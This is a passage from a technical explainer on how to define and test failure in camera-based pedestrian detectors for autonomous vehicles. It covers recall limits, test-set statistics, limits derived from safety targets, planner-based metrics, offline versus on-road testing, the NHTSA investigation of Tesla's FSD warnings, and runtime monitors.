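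*Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023) gives a set of absolute limits for a simulated car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. When the car's radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the camera-based detector has to decide whether it is a person. The requirements for the detector include:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
- no more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
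- no more than 0.1% false alarms per image, or one in 1,000 images
- no pedestrian missed in more than one image out of five, in 99% of five-image sequences
- an estimated position within 50 centimetres of the true one.

The last requirement would catch a raindrop that shifts the bounding box even if the detector still finds the pedestrian. The limit on false alarms reflects a judgement that the driver can still brake if the system misses someone, but cannot counteract emergency braking for an object that isn't a person.

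The developers adapted these requirements from earlier work on pedestrian detection. They took the 93% from an example in published guidance on safety arguments for machine learning and checked it in a feasibility analysis and system tests. Reusing limits makes it easier to compare systems, but it doesn't establish that missing seven pedestrians in 100 is safe. The system is restricted to clear daytime weather with no dirt on the sensors, so nobody has shown that these limits would be suitable when the lens is wet.

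A limit on recall over a whole test set constrains only an average. *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* (2026), a review of sensors for autonomous vehicles, warns that a network can keep an acceptable average accuracy while its errors concentrate in rare combinations of distance, weather, object type and occlusion. For example, if 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set are far away and wearing dark clothes, and fog makes the detector miss all 20, overall pedestrian recall falls by at most two percentage points.

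A worst-case limit applies to each group separately, and the detector fails if it breaks the limit in any group. This protects the 20 distant pedestrians, but missing one of them lowers that group's recall by five percentage points, so a single unlucky miss can decide the result. Adding groups also makes a false verdict more likely. If the detector has a 5% chance of breaking the limit by luck in each of 20 independent groups, it has a 64% chance of failing in at least one.

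Limits can also be sharp or graded. With a sharp limit at five points, a fall of 4.9 points is acceptable and a fall of 5.1 is not, although the two are practically the same. MoDALAS allows graded requirements for some of the rover's other measurements. Tyre pressure, for example, scores 1 at 221 kilopascals and drops steadily to 0 at 207 and 235. But the rover has to act on the score, so the developers convert it to a yes or no at 0.5, which amounts to sharp limits at 214 and 228 kilopascals. The score still shows how close the rover is to breaking the requirement.

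For fog, the tester can plot recall against density, a form of reporting that *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* recommends. A reader who wants a stricter limit can then find the density at which recall falls below it without repeating the test. But the curve may not fall steadily. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* applied 17 kinds of alteration to photographs of people, and for two of them a stronger alteration did not always move the detector's behaviour further from its behaviour on clean images. A tester who stops at the first density that passes, or the first that fails, may therefore misjudge which densities cause failure.

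The failure definition should also state the confidence threshold and whether the car may change it while driving. In the same study, the threshold that gave the best F-score was about 0.27 for clean images but about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones.

### How many pedestrians a 1% limit needs

In a test set of 200 pedestrians, each pedestrian accounts for half a percentage point of recall. If Enlil's 1% means one percentage point, detecting three fewer pedestrians is enough to put the fog in category 2. A difference that small could easily be due to which 200 pedestrians happened to be photographed.

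The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a recall of r measured on n pedestrians is

standard error = √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

With r = 0.70 and n = 200, the standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. If the tester compares 200 pedestrians photographed in clear weather with 200 others photographed in fog, both measured rates are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times larger, or 4.6 points. About 95% of such tests would give a result within nine points of the true difference. Even if the fog had no effect, the measured rate would fall by more than one point in about four tests out of ten.

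A paired comparison uses the same pedestrians twice, once on clean images and once with simulated fog. Most of them get the same result both times, so the uncertainty comes only from those whose result changes. If the fog makes the detector lose b pedestrians and gain c others,

fall in recall = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose the detector misses eight pedestrians it had detected before and detects two it had missed. Recall falls by 6 ÷ 200, or three points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% range for the true fall is about −0.1 to 6.1 points. This range is far narrower than in the unpaired test, but it still includes both no effect and a fall six times the limit.

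| Comparison | 95% margin with 200 pedestrians | Pedestrians needed for a margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Different pedestrians in each set | ±9 points | About 64,500 per set |
| Same pedestrians, one in 20 changing | ±3.1 points | About 7,700 |

Enlil and MoDALAS both use paired comparisons, which are a major advantage of simulated weather. The remaining uncertainty is about how the detector would perform on other pedestrians. Running the test again on the same images would not reduce it, because the detector would produce the same outputs.

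These calculations treat each pedestrian as separate evidence, but people in the same photograph share its lighting and background, so the true margin is probably wider. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* accounts for this with a paired bootstrap. A program draws 1,650 photographs at random from the 1,650 in the test set, with repeats allowed, and includes all the altered versions of each photograph it draws. It recalculates the scores, repeats the process 2,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With video, the tester would draw whole drives at random, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

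The failure definition also has to cover inconclusive results. Passing a detector unless the test proves that it broke the limit favours a developer with a small test set, which can prove almost nothing. For a system that could injure people, it is better to fail the detector unless the test proves that it kept within the limit. A small test set then counts against the developer, who has a reason to collect more images. This rule requires a limit that a test of realistic size can verify, and 200 pedestrians are too few to verify a 1% limit.

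### Finding examples of every category

Enlil needs limits, although Enki can run without them. Enlil trains its second network on examples of every behaviour category, so each raindrop has to be assigned to a category. Random sampling tends to produce many examples of one category and very few of another.

Enlil runs a separate search for each category. Each search works like Enki's, but discards every context outside the target category and compares the condition's settings as well as the detector's behaviour. The archive for category 2 might therefore contain a small, sharp drop near the kerb and a large, blurred one higher up, if both make the detector miss pedestrians without lowering overall recall by more than 5%.

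Langford tried this with fog, lens flare, raindrops and falling rain on KITTI and on the Waymo Open Dataset, another set of driving images. Every archive contained equal numbers of the three categories. To fill a balanced archive of 1,200 fog contexts on KITTI, Enlil generated 1,691 candidates, while Langford projected that random sampling would need 15,285. For raindrops, the figures were 1,428 and 2,712. The search added about an hour to each trial on one workstation, and networks trained on the balanced archives were on average at least as accurate as those trained on random ones.

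The table shows how random contexts were divided between the categories in the largest trials. The percentages are calculated from the published ratios.

| Condition | KITTI, categories 1:2:3 | KITTI, share in 1 or 2 | Waymo, categories 1:2:3 | Waymo, share in 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 19:1:6 | 77% | 6:2:1 | 89% |
| Lens flare | 1:1:13 | 13% | 1:8:50 | 15% |
| Raindrop | 1:1:4 | 33% | 1:3:16 | 20% |
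| Falling rain | 19:1:1 | 95% | 9:1:1 | 91% |

The KITTI detector's 77% failure rate in fog depends on the permitted range, as with image brightness, so it does not mean that the detector fails in 77% of all fog. The fog's density and intensity each ran from 0 to 100% of the simulator's scale. Suppose a detector fails whenever density is above 25%. If the tester draws densities evenly between 0 and 100%, it fails in 75% of the contexts. If the range stops at 50%, it fails in half of them, and if the range stops at 25%, it fails in none.

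The raindrop figures have the same problem. In the Enki experiments, the largest drop on a KITTI image had a radius of about a tenth of the image's width, but Enlil allowed radii of up to a third. A drop of that size at the centre covers nearly two-thirds of the image, so some of the failures involve objects that no detector could have found. A smaller maximum radius would probably have moved many contexts into category 3.

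To estimate a real failure rate, the tester needs to know how often each context occurs. If a car spends 1% of its driving time in fog, and the fog is dense enough to cause failure for a tenth of that time, the detector fails in fog for 0.1% of the car's driving time. Like Enki's archives, Enlil's can't provide such an estimate, because two-thirds of their contexts belong to categories 1 and 2 by design.

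### Working back from a safety target

An engineer can start from how often the whole system may fail and calculate how well the network must perform, instead of choosing a limit such as 5% directly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft on the ground. A neural network checks each camera image for "No Entry" signs beside the taxiway, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The calculation has six steps.

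1. **Rate the harm.** A missing warning counts as a "minor" failure, because the pilots are still the main safeguard and should see the sign themselves. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. **Divide the allowance.** Other parts of the system can fail too, so missed signs get only part of it, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs per flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.
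3. **Count the images.** The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs three seconds to react, and the system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. Reacting and braking take up about 66 metres, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds. Pai uses a sequence of 12 images.
4. **Choose a voting rule.** The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, so seven misses cause a failure.
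5. **Calculate the chance of seven or more misses.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the chance is

   P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

   where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.
6. **Set the limit.** The target is just met when p is 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 for safety, so the network needs a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

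The table applies the formula to several values of p.

| Share of images in which the network misses the sign | Chance of missing the sign altogether |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.124 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 260 |
| 0.40 | 1 in 6 |

In the earlier example, a raindrop lowered a detector's recall for cyclists from 0.90 to 0.60. If the sign detector got worse by the same amount, its chance of missing a sign would rise from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 6. A relative limit of a few points would therefore be too loose for a detector that only just met the target in clear weather.

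Pai also calculates how many test images are needed to check the limit. The difference between 0.124 and 0.1 is 0.024, and Pai allows the measured error to be off by half of that, 0.012, with a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. A formula that holds for any distribution of the data gives

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393

independent images. Pai calls this a pessimistic figure. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would reduce it to about 6,800.

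The weak point is the assumption in step 5 that misses are independent. The 12 images show the same sign within about a second, so a raindrop that hides it in one will probably hide it in the others. Suppose the network finds the sign in every image on 90% of approaches, but a raindrop hides it in every image on the other 10%. Recall is 0.9, as required, but the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

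Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements, as long as engineers use realistic, dependent images to check them. This holds only if the check includes whole approaches, because the system in the example would pass a test of recall alone. Checking whole approaches takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure.

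Pai leaves altered images for future work, but suggests dividing the permitted error of 0.124 between ordinary and abnormal inputs. If ordinary errors use 0.10, 0.024 is left for raindrops. A drop that lowers recall by 0.30 would stay within that allowance if it were on the lens for 8% of approaches, since 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024. But the system would miss about 1 sign in 6 on those approaches, raising the overall miss rate to about 1 in 80, more than 60 times the target. The system would meet the target only if such drops were present on no more than about 0.1% of approaches. A limit on average error is therefore unsafe for rare but severe conditions, and the engineer has to calculate the failure rate for each condition before averaging.

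A derived limit still depends on judgement. If the pilots were not watching for signs, a missing warning would be more serious and the target would be stricter. The choice of voting rule and formula matters too. An earlier analysis of the same braking system allowed the network to miss 19% of images and required only five hits. Under the formula above, that combination fails about twice as often as Pai's target permits. Pai also leaves out false alarms and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. An engineer who disagrees with any of these steps can change it and recalculate the limit, which is an advantage over using a borrowed figure such as 93%.

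### Requiring the right answer every time

A voting rule tolerates occasional misses, but some tasks require the right answer every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to large language models, including on questions about images. They argue that people can hand over critical or automated work only if they are confident the model will complete it without failures. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants.

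The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some inconsistency is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of four correct answers in a row if its errors are independent. The questions are also harder for these models than everyday questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that had caused at least one error in a preliminary test.

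Repeating a test on the same image would add nothing for a detector with fixed weights, because its answer would not change. A tester could instead place a raindrop in four slightly different positions and count a pedestrian as found only if the detector finds her every time. Suppose recall is 0.90 in each position. The stricter recall is also 0.90 if the detector always misses the same people, 0.66 if its misses are independent, and 0.60 if it never misses the same person twice.

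The pedestrian-braking requirements in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* allow one miss in five images but not two. This rule is stricter than the 7% limit on misses. A detector that missed a pedestrian in 7% of images, independently each time, would break the five-image rule in about 4% of sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%. To comply, it would have to miss the pedestrian in no more than about 3.3% of images.

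Two detectors can rank in opposite orders under voting and strict consistency. Both detectors in the table have a recall of 0.90 over 12 images of each sign, but one misses images at random while the other misses every image of the same tenth of the signs.

| Misses | Signs found in at least 6 of 12 images | Signs found in all 12 images |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 99.995% | 28% |
| Always the same signs | 90% | 90% |

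The detector that always misses the same signs is far better by the consistency standard, but it would be far worse in Pai's braking system because the aircraft would get no warning at one sign in ten. Strict consistency suits a machine that acts on each image separately, while a machine that combines several images before acting can tolerate scattered misses.

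## Judging whether a perception error matters to the whole system

An aircraft taxiing towards a sign can tolerate scattered misses because its camera gets another look a fraction of a second later. A car may not have time for another look at a pedestrian. That depends on the car's speed, the pedestrian's position, and the planner, which is the software that chooses the car's path and speed from the list of detected objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian for half a second, that person may be walking along the far pavement or stepping off the kerb, but both misses lower recall by the same amount.

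A wrong output from the detector is a component-level failure, and a harmful or unacceptable action by the car is a system-level failure. To decide which component-level failures matter, the tester has to calculate or observe what the car does as a result.

### How many frames the car can afford to miss

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) on a wet road when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The detector processes ten frames a second. The car starts braking 0.3 seconds after the first detection and loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. If the detector misses the pedestrian in the first n frames,

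room left after stopping = 30 − 13.9 × (n ÷ 10 + 0.3) − 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5)

The middle term is the distance the car covers before it starts braking. The last term, 19.3 metres, is the braking distance.

| Frames missed | Distance covered during the misses | Distance to the pedestrian when braking starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 25.8 m | Stops 6.5 m short of her |
| 4 | 5.6 m | 20.3 m | Stops 1.0 m short of her |
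| 5 | 6.9 m | 18.9 m | Hits her at 7 km/h |
| 10 | 13.9 m | 11.9 m | Hits her at 31 km/h |
| 20 | 27.8 m | Braking never starts | Hits her at 50 km/h |

The car can miss at most four frames and still stop in time. On a dry road, where it might slow by 7 metres per second every second, it could miss eight. Rain therefore lowers the limit as well as making misses more likely. If the pedestrian were 60 metres away on the wet road, the limit would be 26 missed frames. At 30 kilometres an hour, it would be 24 even with the pedestrian at 30 metres.

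These figures assume that the car brakes at the first detection. A planner that waits for three detections in a row, to avoid braking for false alarms, needs two more frames, so it can tolerate only two misses. If a raindrop makes the detector find the pedestrian only in every other frame, starting with the first, recall is about 0.50 whichever planner the car uses. The planner that needs three detections in a row never brakes, but one that accepts any three detections brakes on the fifth frame, and the car stops a metre short of the pedestrian.

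### Weighting errors by the task

One way to include these consequences in the definition of failure is to count only errors that could change what the car does. *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* derives these errors from a requirement for the whole system.

1. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, the car must always stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is there.
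2. They run the detector on labelled scenes and fill in a confusion matrix, a table that counts what the detector reported for each thing that was really present.
3. They turn the counts into probabilities, such as the chance that the detector reports an empty crossing when someone is on it.
4. They combine these probabilities with a model of how the car's controller responds to each report, and calculate the chance that the car meets the requirement.

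An ordinary confusion matrix treats all detections equally. The task-relevant version records whether the logical statements that affect the controller's decision are correct. Suppose 100 scenes each show two pedestrians at a crossing, and the detector finds both in 60 scenes and only one in the other 40. Recall is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.80. But the statement "there is a pedestrian at the crossing" is correct in all 100 scenes, so the car stops every time.

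The paper reports that its metrics give less conservative estimates of the system's performance, as this example suggests they would. It demonstrates the metrics with a car, a pedestrian and PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, and checks the calculated probabilities in simulation. The example also shows a danger in the method, because the car may set off towards the pedestrian it missed if the detected one finishes crossing first. The requirement therefore has to cover the whole encounter.

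Related work on proposition-labelled confusion matrices also accounts for each object's distance, and finds that the best detector depends heavily on the planner and controller. Invented figures for two detectors show how this can happen. Each detector observes a pedestrian once from each of three distances, and its misses are independent.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding her at 55 m | 0.40 | 0.60 |
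| Chance of finding her at 35 m | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance of finding her at 15 m | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Average recall | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Chance of not stopping in time from 50 km/h | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of not stopping in time from 30 km/h | 0.2% | 1.4% |

From 50 kilometres an hour, the car in the earlier example needs 23.5 metres to react and stop, so detecting the pedestrian at 15 metres is too late. Detector A fails if it misses the pedestrian at both longer distances, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. From 30 kilometres an hour, the car needs only 9.4 metres, so detection at 15 metres is soon enough and detector A becomes the safer choice. Average recall is nearly the same for both detectors, so it would not help an engineer choose between them at either speed.

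A simpler method is to draw a danger zone around the car and count misses inside it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises a perception system for missing objects in such zones and also considers how long it takes to detect them. It bases the zones on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Under RSS, the smallest safe distance to a vehicle ahead is

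d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − w² ÷ (2B)

where v is the car's speed, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the car's response time. The car might accelerate at up to a while responding and then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the vehicle ahead might brake at up to B.

For a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 17.3 metres if the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed and 29.4 metres if it is stationary. Missing a vehicle 25 metres ahead therefore counts only if that vehicle is stationary. If the tester raises the braking rate b to 7, which suits a dry road, the safe distance to a stationary vehicle falls to 23.0 metres and the same miss no longer counts. Some errors that are dangerous in rain will therefore be missed unless a test in simulated rain uses a wet-road value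 for b.

*EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection to errors about objects, and weights the object errors by how critical the situation is and how severe a collision would be. Both papers state that a good score cannot guarantee a safe vehicle, since the scores assess only perception. For example, a car that detects every object in its danger zone can still steer into one.

### Comparing the plans

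A tester who has the planner itself doesn't need to guess which objects matter to it. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) measures the effect of a detector's mistakes on the driving plan. The tester runs the planner once with the true objects from the labels and once with the detected objects. For each moment t in the next few seconds, the planner gives a probability for every position the car might occupy. The score is

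score = Σ D(P_t, Q_t)

where P_t holds the probabilities based on the true objects, Q_t holds those based on the detected objects, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare a network's output on clean and altered images. A score of zero means that the detector's mistakes made no difference to the plan.

The invented example below reduces the plan to a single choice between braking and continuing.

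| Detector's mistake | Chance of braking, true objects | Chance of braking, detected objects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian on the far pavement | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Misses a pedestrian stepping into the road | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.99 |
| Reports a pedestrian who does not exist | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

The paper found that this metric gives some detections less weight because of the object's speed and distance from the car, although nobody had programmed it to. In generated scenes where the planner-based metric and the standard ones disagreed, people sided with the planner-based metric 79% of the time. This is good evidence that it corrects some obvious mistakes in the standard scores, but it doesn't show that the metric predicts crashes, because people judged the scenes without watching what a car did in them.

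The last two rows of the table have the same score because the formula measures how much the plan changes, regardless of whether the change is dangerous. Safety engineers and regulators do distinguish between unnecessary braking and missed braking, though not always in the same way. NHTSA closed an investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, by contrast, sets stricter requirements for false alarms than for misses. A tester who uses the planner-based score should therefore report the two mistakes separately.

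The score also depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner ignores cyclists, its plan doesn't change when the detector misses one, so the detector gets a perfect score despite an error that could kill someone. A developer who later improves the planner has to run the comparison again.

### Recorded images and running systems

All the methods so far can use recorded scenes, where the car's decisions don't affect the next image. Testers call this offline testing. In online testing, the network controls a real or simulated car, so its decisions affect the next image. To test the effect of a raindrop, the tester adds it to every frame from the simulated camera, lets the car drive, and records whether it breaks a rule. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) gives collisions and leaving the road as examples of violations.

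A small error can grow in online testing. Suppose a network steers the car directly from camera images, and its wheel angle is wrong by half a degree in every frame. If the error alternates between left and right, the car wobbles slightly. If it is always to the left, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drifts about 0.85 metres sideways over 23 metres of road, far enough for a car of ordinary width to reach the edge of its lane. At 50 kilometres an hour this takes less than two seconds. The mean absolute error, the usual offline measure, is half a degree in both cases:

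mean absolute error = Σ |correct angle − predicted angle| ÷ number of images

In practice, the network might detect that the car is near the line and steer back. A recorded drive can't show whether it would, because every image comes from the path the original driver took.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often this matters. They tested three publicly available steering networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. They described each driving scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, speed and weather, and generated the scenes in a commercial simulator. The offline tests compared each network's steering angles with angles calculated from the shape of the road. In the online tests, the network steered while the researchers watched for safety violations. The experiments covered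 more than 700 scenarios and took about 350 hours of simulation.

Large offline errors always led to severe safety violations online, but many scenarios with small offline errors also ended in violations. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the latter violations to errors accumulating over time. The same group's earlier study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had compared only two of the networks.

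| | Safety violation online | No safety violation online |
|---|---|---|
| Large offline error | Always | Never |
| Small offline error | Many scenarios | Remaining scenarios |

The group then tried to save simulation time by looking for conditions, such as a particular combination of road and weather, under which the quicker test could replace simulation. They found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. Even in the most favourable conditions they identified, a developer who skipped the simulation would therefore have been wrong about three times in ten.

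These networks produced steering angles, so the proportions may differ for a detector that passes a list of objects to a planner. A planner with memory could smooth out errors that a steering network would pass straight to the wheels. The general explanation still applies. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) rejects average prediction error as a guide to performance on the road because nobody can trace how individual errors, which may be small, lead to a failure.

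A different measure might do better with the same recordings. The study that introduced E2E-LD, a metric for lane detectors based on how far the car would stray sideways, compared it with standard accuracy and F-scores for four types of detector. The correlations were −0.55 or stronger, and the researchers concluded that some recent gains in the standard scores may have made driving worse. That conclusion depends on how they scored E2E-LD, because if a higher value means the car strays further, a negative correlation would show that the more accurate detectors also kept the car closer to its path.

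*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also tries to predict online performance from recorded drives, and tests its metrics in simulation and on real platforms. It too lists the accumulation of small errors among the reasons the usual offline scores fall short. Better offline metrics would be valuable because developers could run them on thousands of hours of existing video, but someone still has to run online tests to find out whether the metrics work.

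*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the newest comparison, tested one camera-based model and one lidar-based model both offline and on a physical vehicle while it was driving, with the same alterations to the sensor data. It ranked the alterations by the harm they did in each kind of test and compared the five worst from each.

| Sensor | Offline measure | Measure on the vehicle | Shared among the five worst |
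|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Mean squared steering error | Failure rate | 0 |
| Camera | Largest steering deviation | Steering jitter | 1 |
| Lidar | Retention loss | Failure rate | 2 |
| Lidar | Trajectory error | Distance from the intended path | 1 |

For the camera model, none of the five alterations with the largest average offline error was among the five that caused the most failures on the vehicle. A developer who could fix only five conditions and chose them by offline error would therefore have missed all five that caused the most failures. The researchers still found a moderate relationship between the offline and vehicle results for the camera, and a weaker one for lidar. These findings are compatible because a measure can separate mild alterations from serious ones and still rank the serious ones in the wrong order.

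The vehicle's failures also clustered at certain points on the route, including the start, where the camera-based model often set off erratically. The lidar-based model had one dominant cluster of collisions early in the route. An average over recorded images would hide where these failures happened, so an engineer would have no reason to look at the starting point.

For a developer testing how raindrops affect a network, Ul Haq and colleagues' results support using recorded images to reject a bad network early, but not to approve one that does well on them. Raindrops that look harmless offline still need at least some tests in a running system, and a sample of them should be chosen at random instead of by offline score.

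### Turning a category into an action

A car on the road has to respond to poor perception before the errors cause a collision. MoDALAS does this by attaching a driving rule to each behaviour category. The rules below are for its demonstration with a small rover on a simulated building-site task. Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second.

| Category | Minimum distance from objects | Maximum speed |
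|---|---|---|
| "Little impact" | 0.5 or 0.8, depending on whether a pedestrian is present | 0.3 or 0.4 |
| "Degraded" | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| "Compromised" | Not applicable | 0 |

The rules are part of a goal model, a diagram that breaks the aim of driving safely into requirements that software can check. While the rover drives, the second network Enlil trained, called a behaviour oracle, predicts the current category from the camera image. If the rover is breaking a rule for that category, MoDALAS selects a prepared response, translates it into commands for that robot and carries it out at a safe moment. It should not, for example, halt the rover in the middle of a fast turn.

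In one scenario, a lorry raises a cloud of dust as the rover approaches a construction worker. The oracle predicts "degraded", and the rover slows down and keeps further from obstacles until the dust settles. In another, sunlight reflected from a windscreen blinds the cameras. The oracle predicts "compromised", and the rover stops until the glare has gone. These scenarios show how the parts work together, but they don't measure how many collisions the system prevents.

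Slowing down is an effective response to intermittent misses. In the braking example, reducing the car's speed from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour raised the number of missed frames it could tolerate from four to 24. Slowing down helps much less if a raindrop hides the pedestrian until the car reaches the crossing.

Keeping a greater distance only helps with obstacles the rover has detected. MoDALAS's rover partly overcomes this limitation by also building a three-dimensional map from lidar and a pair of cameras, so it may steer around a person its object detector failed to identify. A vehicle that relied on the object detector alone would benefit less from the rule.

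Stopping suits a slow rover on a building site, but a car that stops in a motorway lane in fog creates a new danger. A car's developer therefore has to test each response in traffic, as well as the categories that trigger it.

### When the failure is a missing warning

Tesla's FSD leaves part of the response to a human driver. When the cameras can't see well enough, the car is supposed to recognise this and alert the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation into that step in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The agency estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) notes that the upgrade could give the agency a basis for seeking a recall.

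Tesla introduced its degradation detection system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if it had been installed. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related.

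The agency places the failure in detection and warning, so it doesn't have to decide how many vehicles a camera may miss in fog, but it does have to decide how early a warning must come. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The car covers 69 metres in that time and another 55 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. The alert therefore has to come at least 124 metres from the stationary vehicle, or about 4.5 seconds before the car would reach it at its original speed. A rule that only required a warning would allow an alert one second before impact, which is too late for the driver to brake.

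The agency's definition of the alleged defect says only that the system must warn "appropriately". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the measurements needed to make this more precise:

- the time from when something first obscures the view to when the system recognises the problem
- the time from recognition to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
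- the number of correct and false triggers of the degradation system, and the threshold at which it triggers.

The letter also asks about false alarms, including whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility changed the number of real hazards its system missed. Another question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The system could detect fog as early as it did before the update and still fail more often if drivers took longer to notice the alert.

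A second sensor, such as radar, can make a camera's miss harmless. NHTSA has asked for the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss, but its contents are not public. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. Musk said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. Electrek disputes the first claim. The dispute is about the whole system's performance, which cannot be judged from the camera's recall alone.

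Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records an extension to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on driver alerts, the radar document and unnecessary braking. After a crash in mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

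Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users on 21 November. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved speed handling in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. They don't define a critical intervention or give separate figures for fog or glare, so the improvement can't be compared with the alleged defect. According to the notes, driver monitoring is also less strict in the faster driving profiles. A driver looking away needs an earlier warning, so an alert that comes early enough in one profile may come too late in another.

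## Recognising failure when the correct answer is missing

When a car drives through real fog, the pedestrians in its camera images are unlabelled. Its computer can count the pedestrians that the detector reports, but calculating recall also requires the number that the detector missed. A limit such as "recall for pedestrians must not fall below 0.80" therefore can't trigger an alarm on the road. People can label recorded images afterwards, but only a small sample of them. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that Tesla's cars would capture over 100 times more images in a day than the largest existing image dataset contained.

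A runtime monitor is a program that looks for signs of failure while the network is in use. Without labels, it cannot check whether an answer is wrong, so it has to use a substitute condition that the car can check, and each such condition misses some failures.

| Method | What counts as failure | Failures it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between outputs | The output changes after a change to the image that shouldn't affect it | Objects missed in both versions |
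| Rules over time | An object disappears or changes implausibly between frames | Objects never detected at all |
| Disagreement | Two networks or sensors give different answers | Errors they share |
| Low confidence | A confidence score is below a limit | Confident errors, and missed objects that have no score |
| Reliability tests | Intermediate results fit a known fault better than normal operation | Faults that nobody listed |
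| Unfamiliar input | The image is unlike the training images | Errors on ordinary images |
| Behaviour oracle | The image shows a condition that lowered recall in earlier tests | Conditions nobody simulated, and misses specific to one scene |

### Relations between outputs

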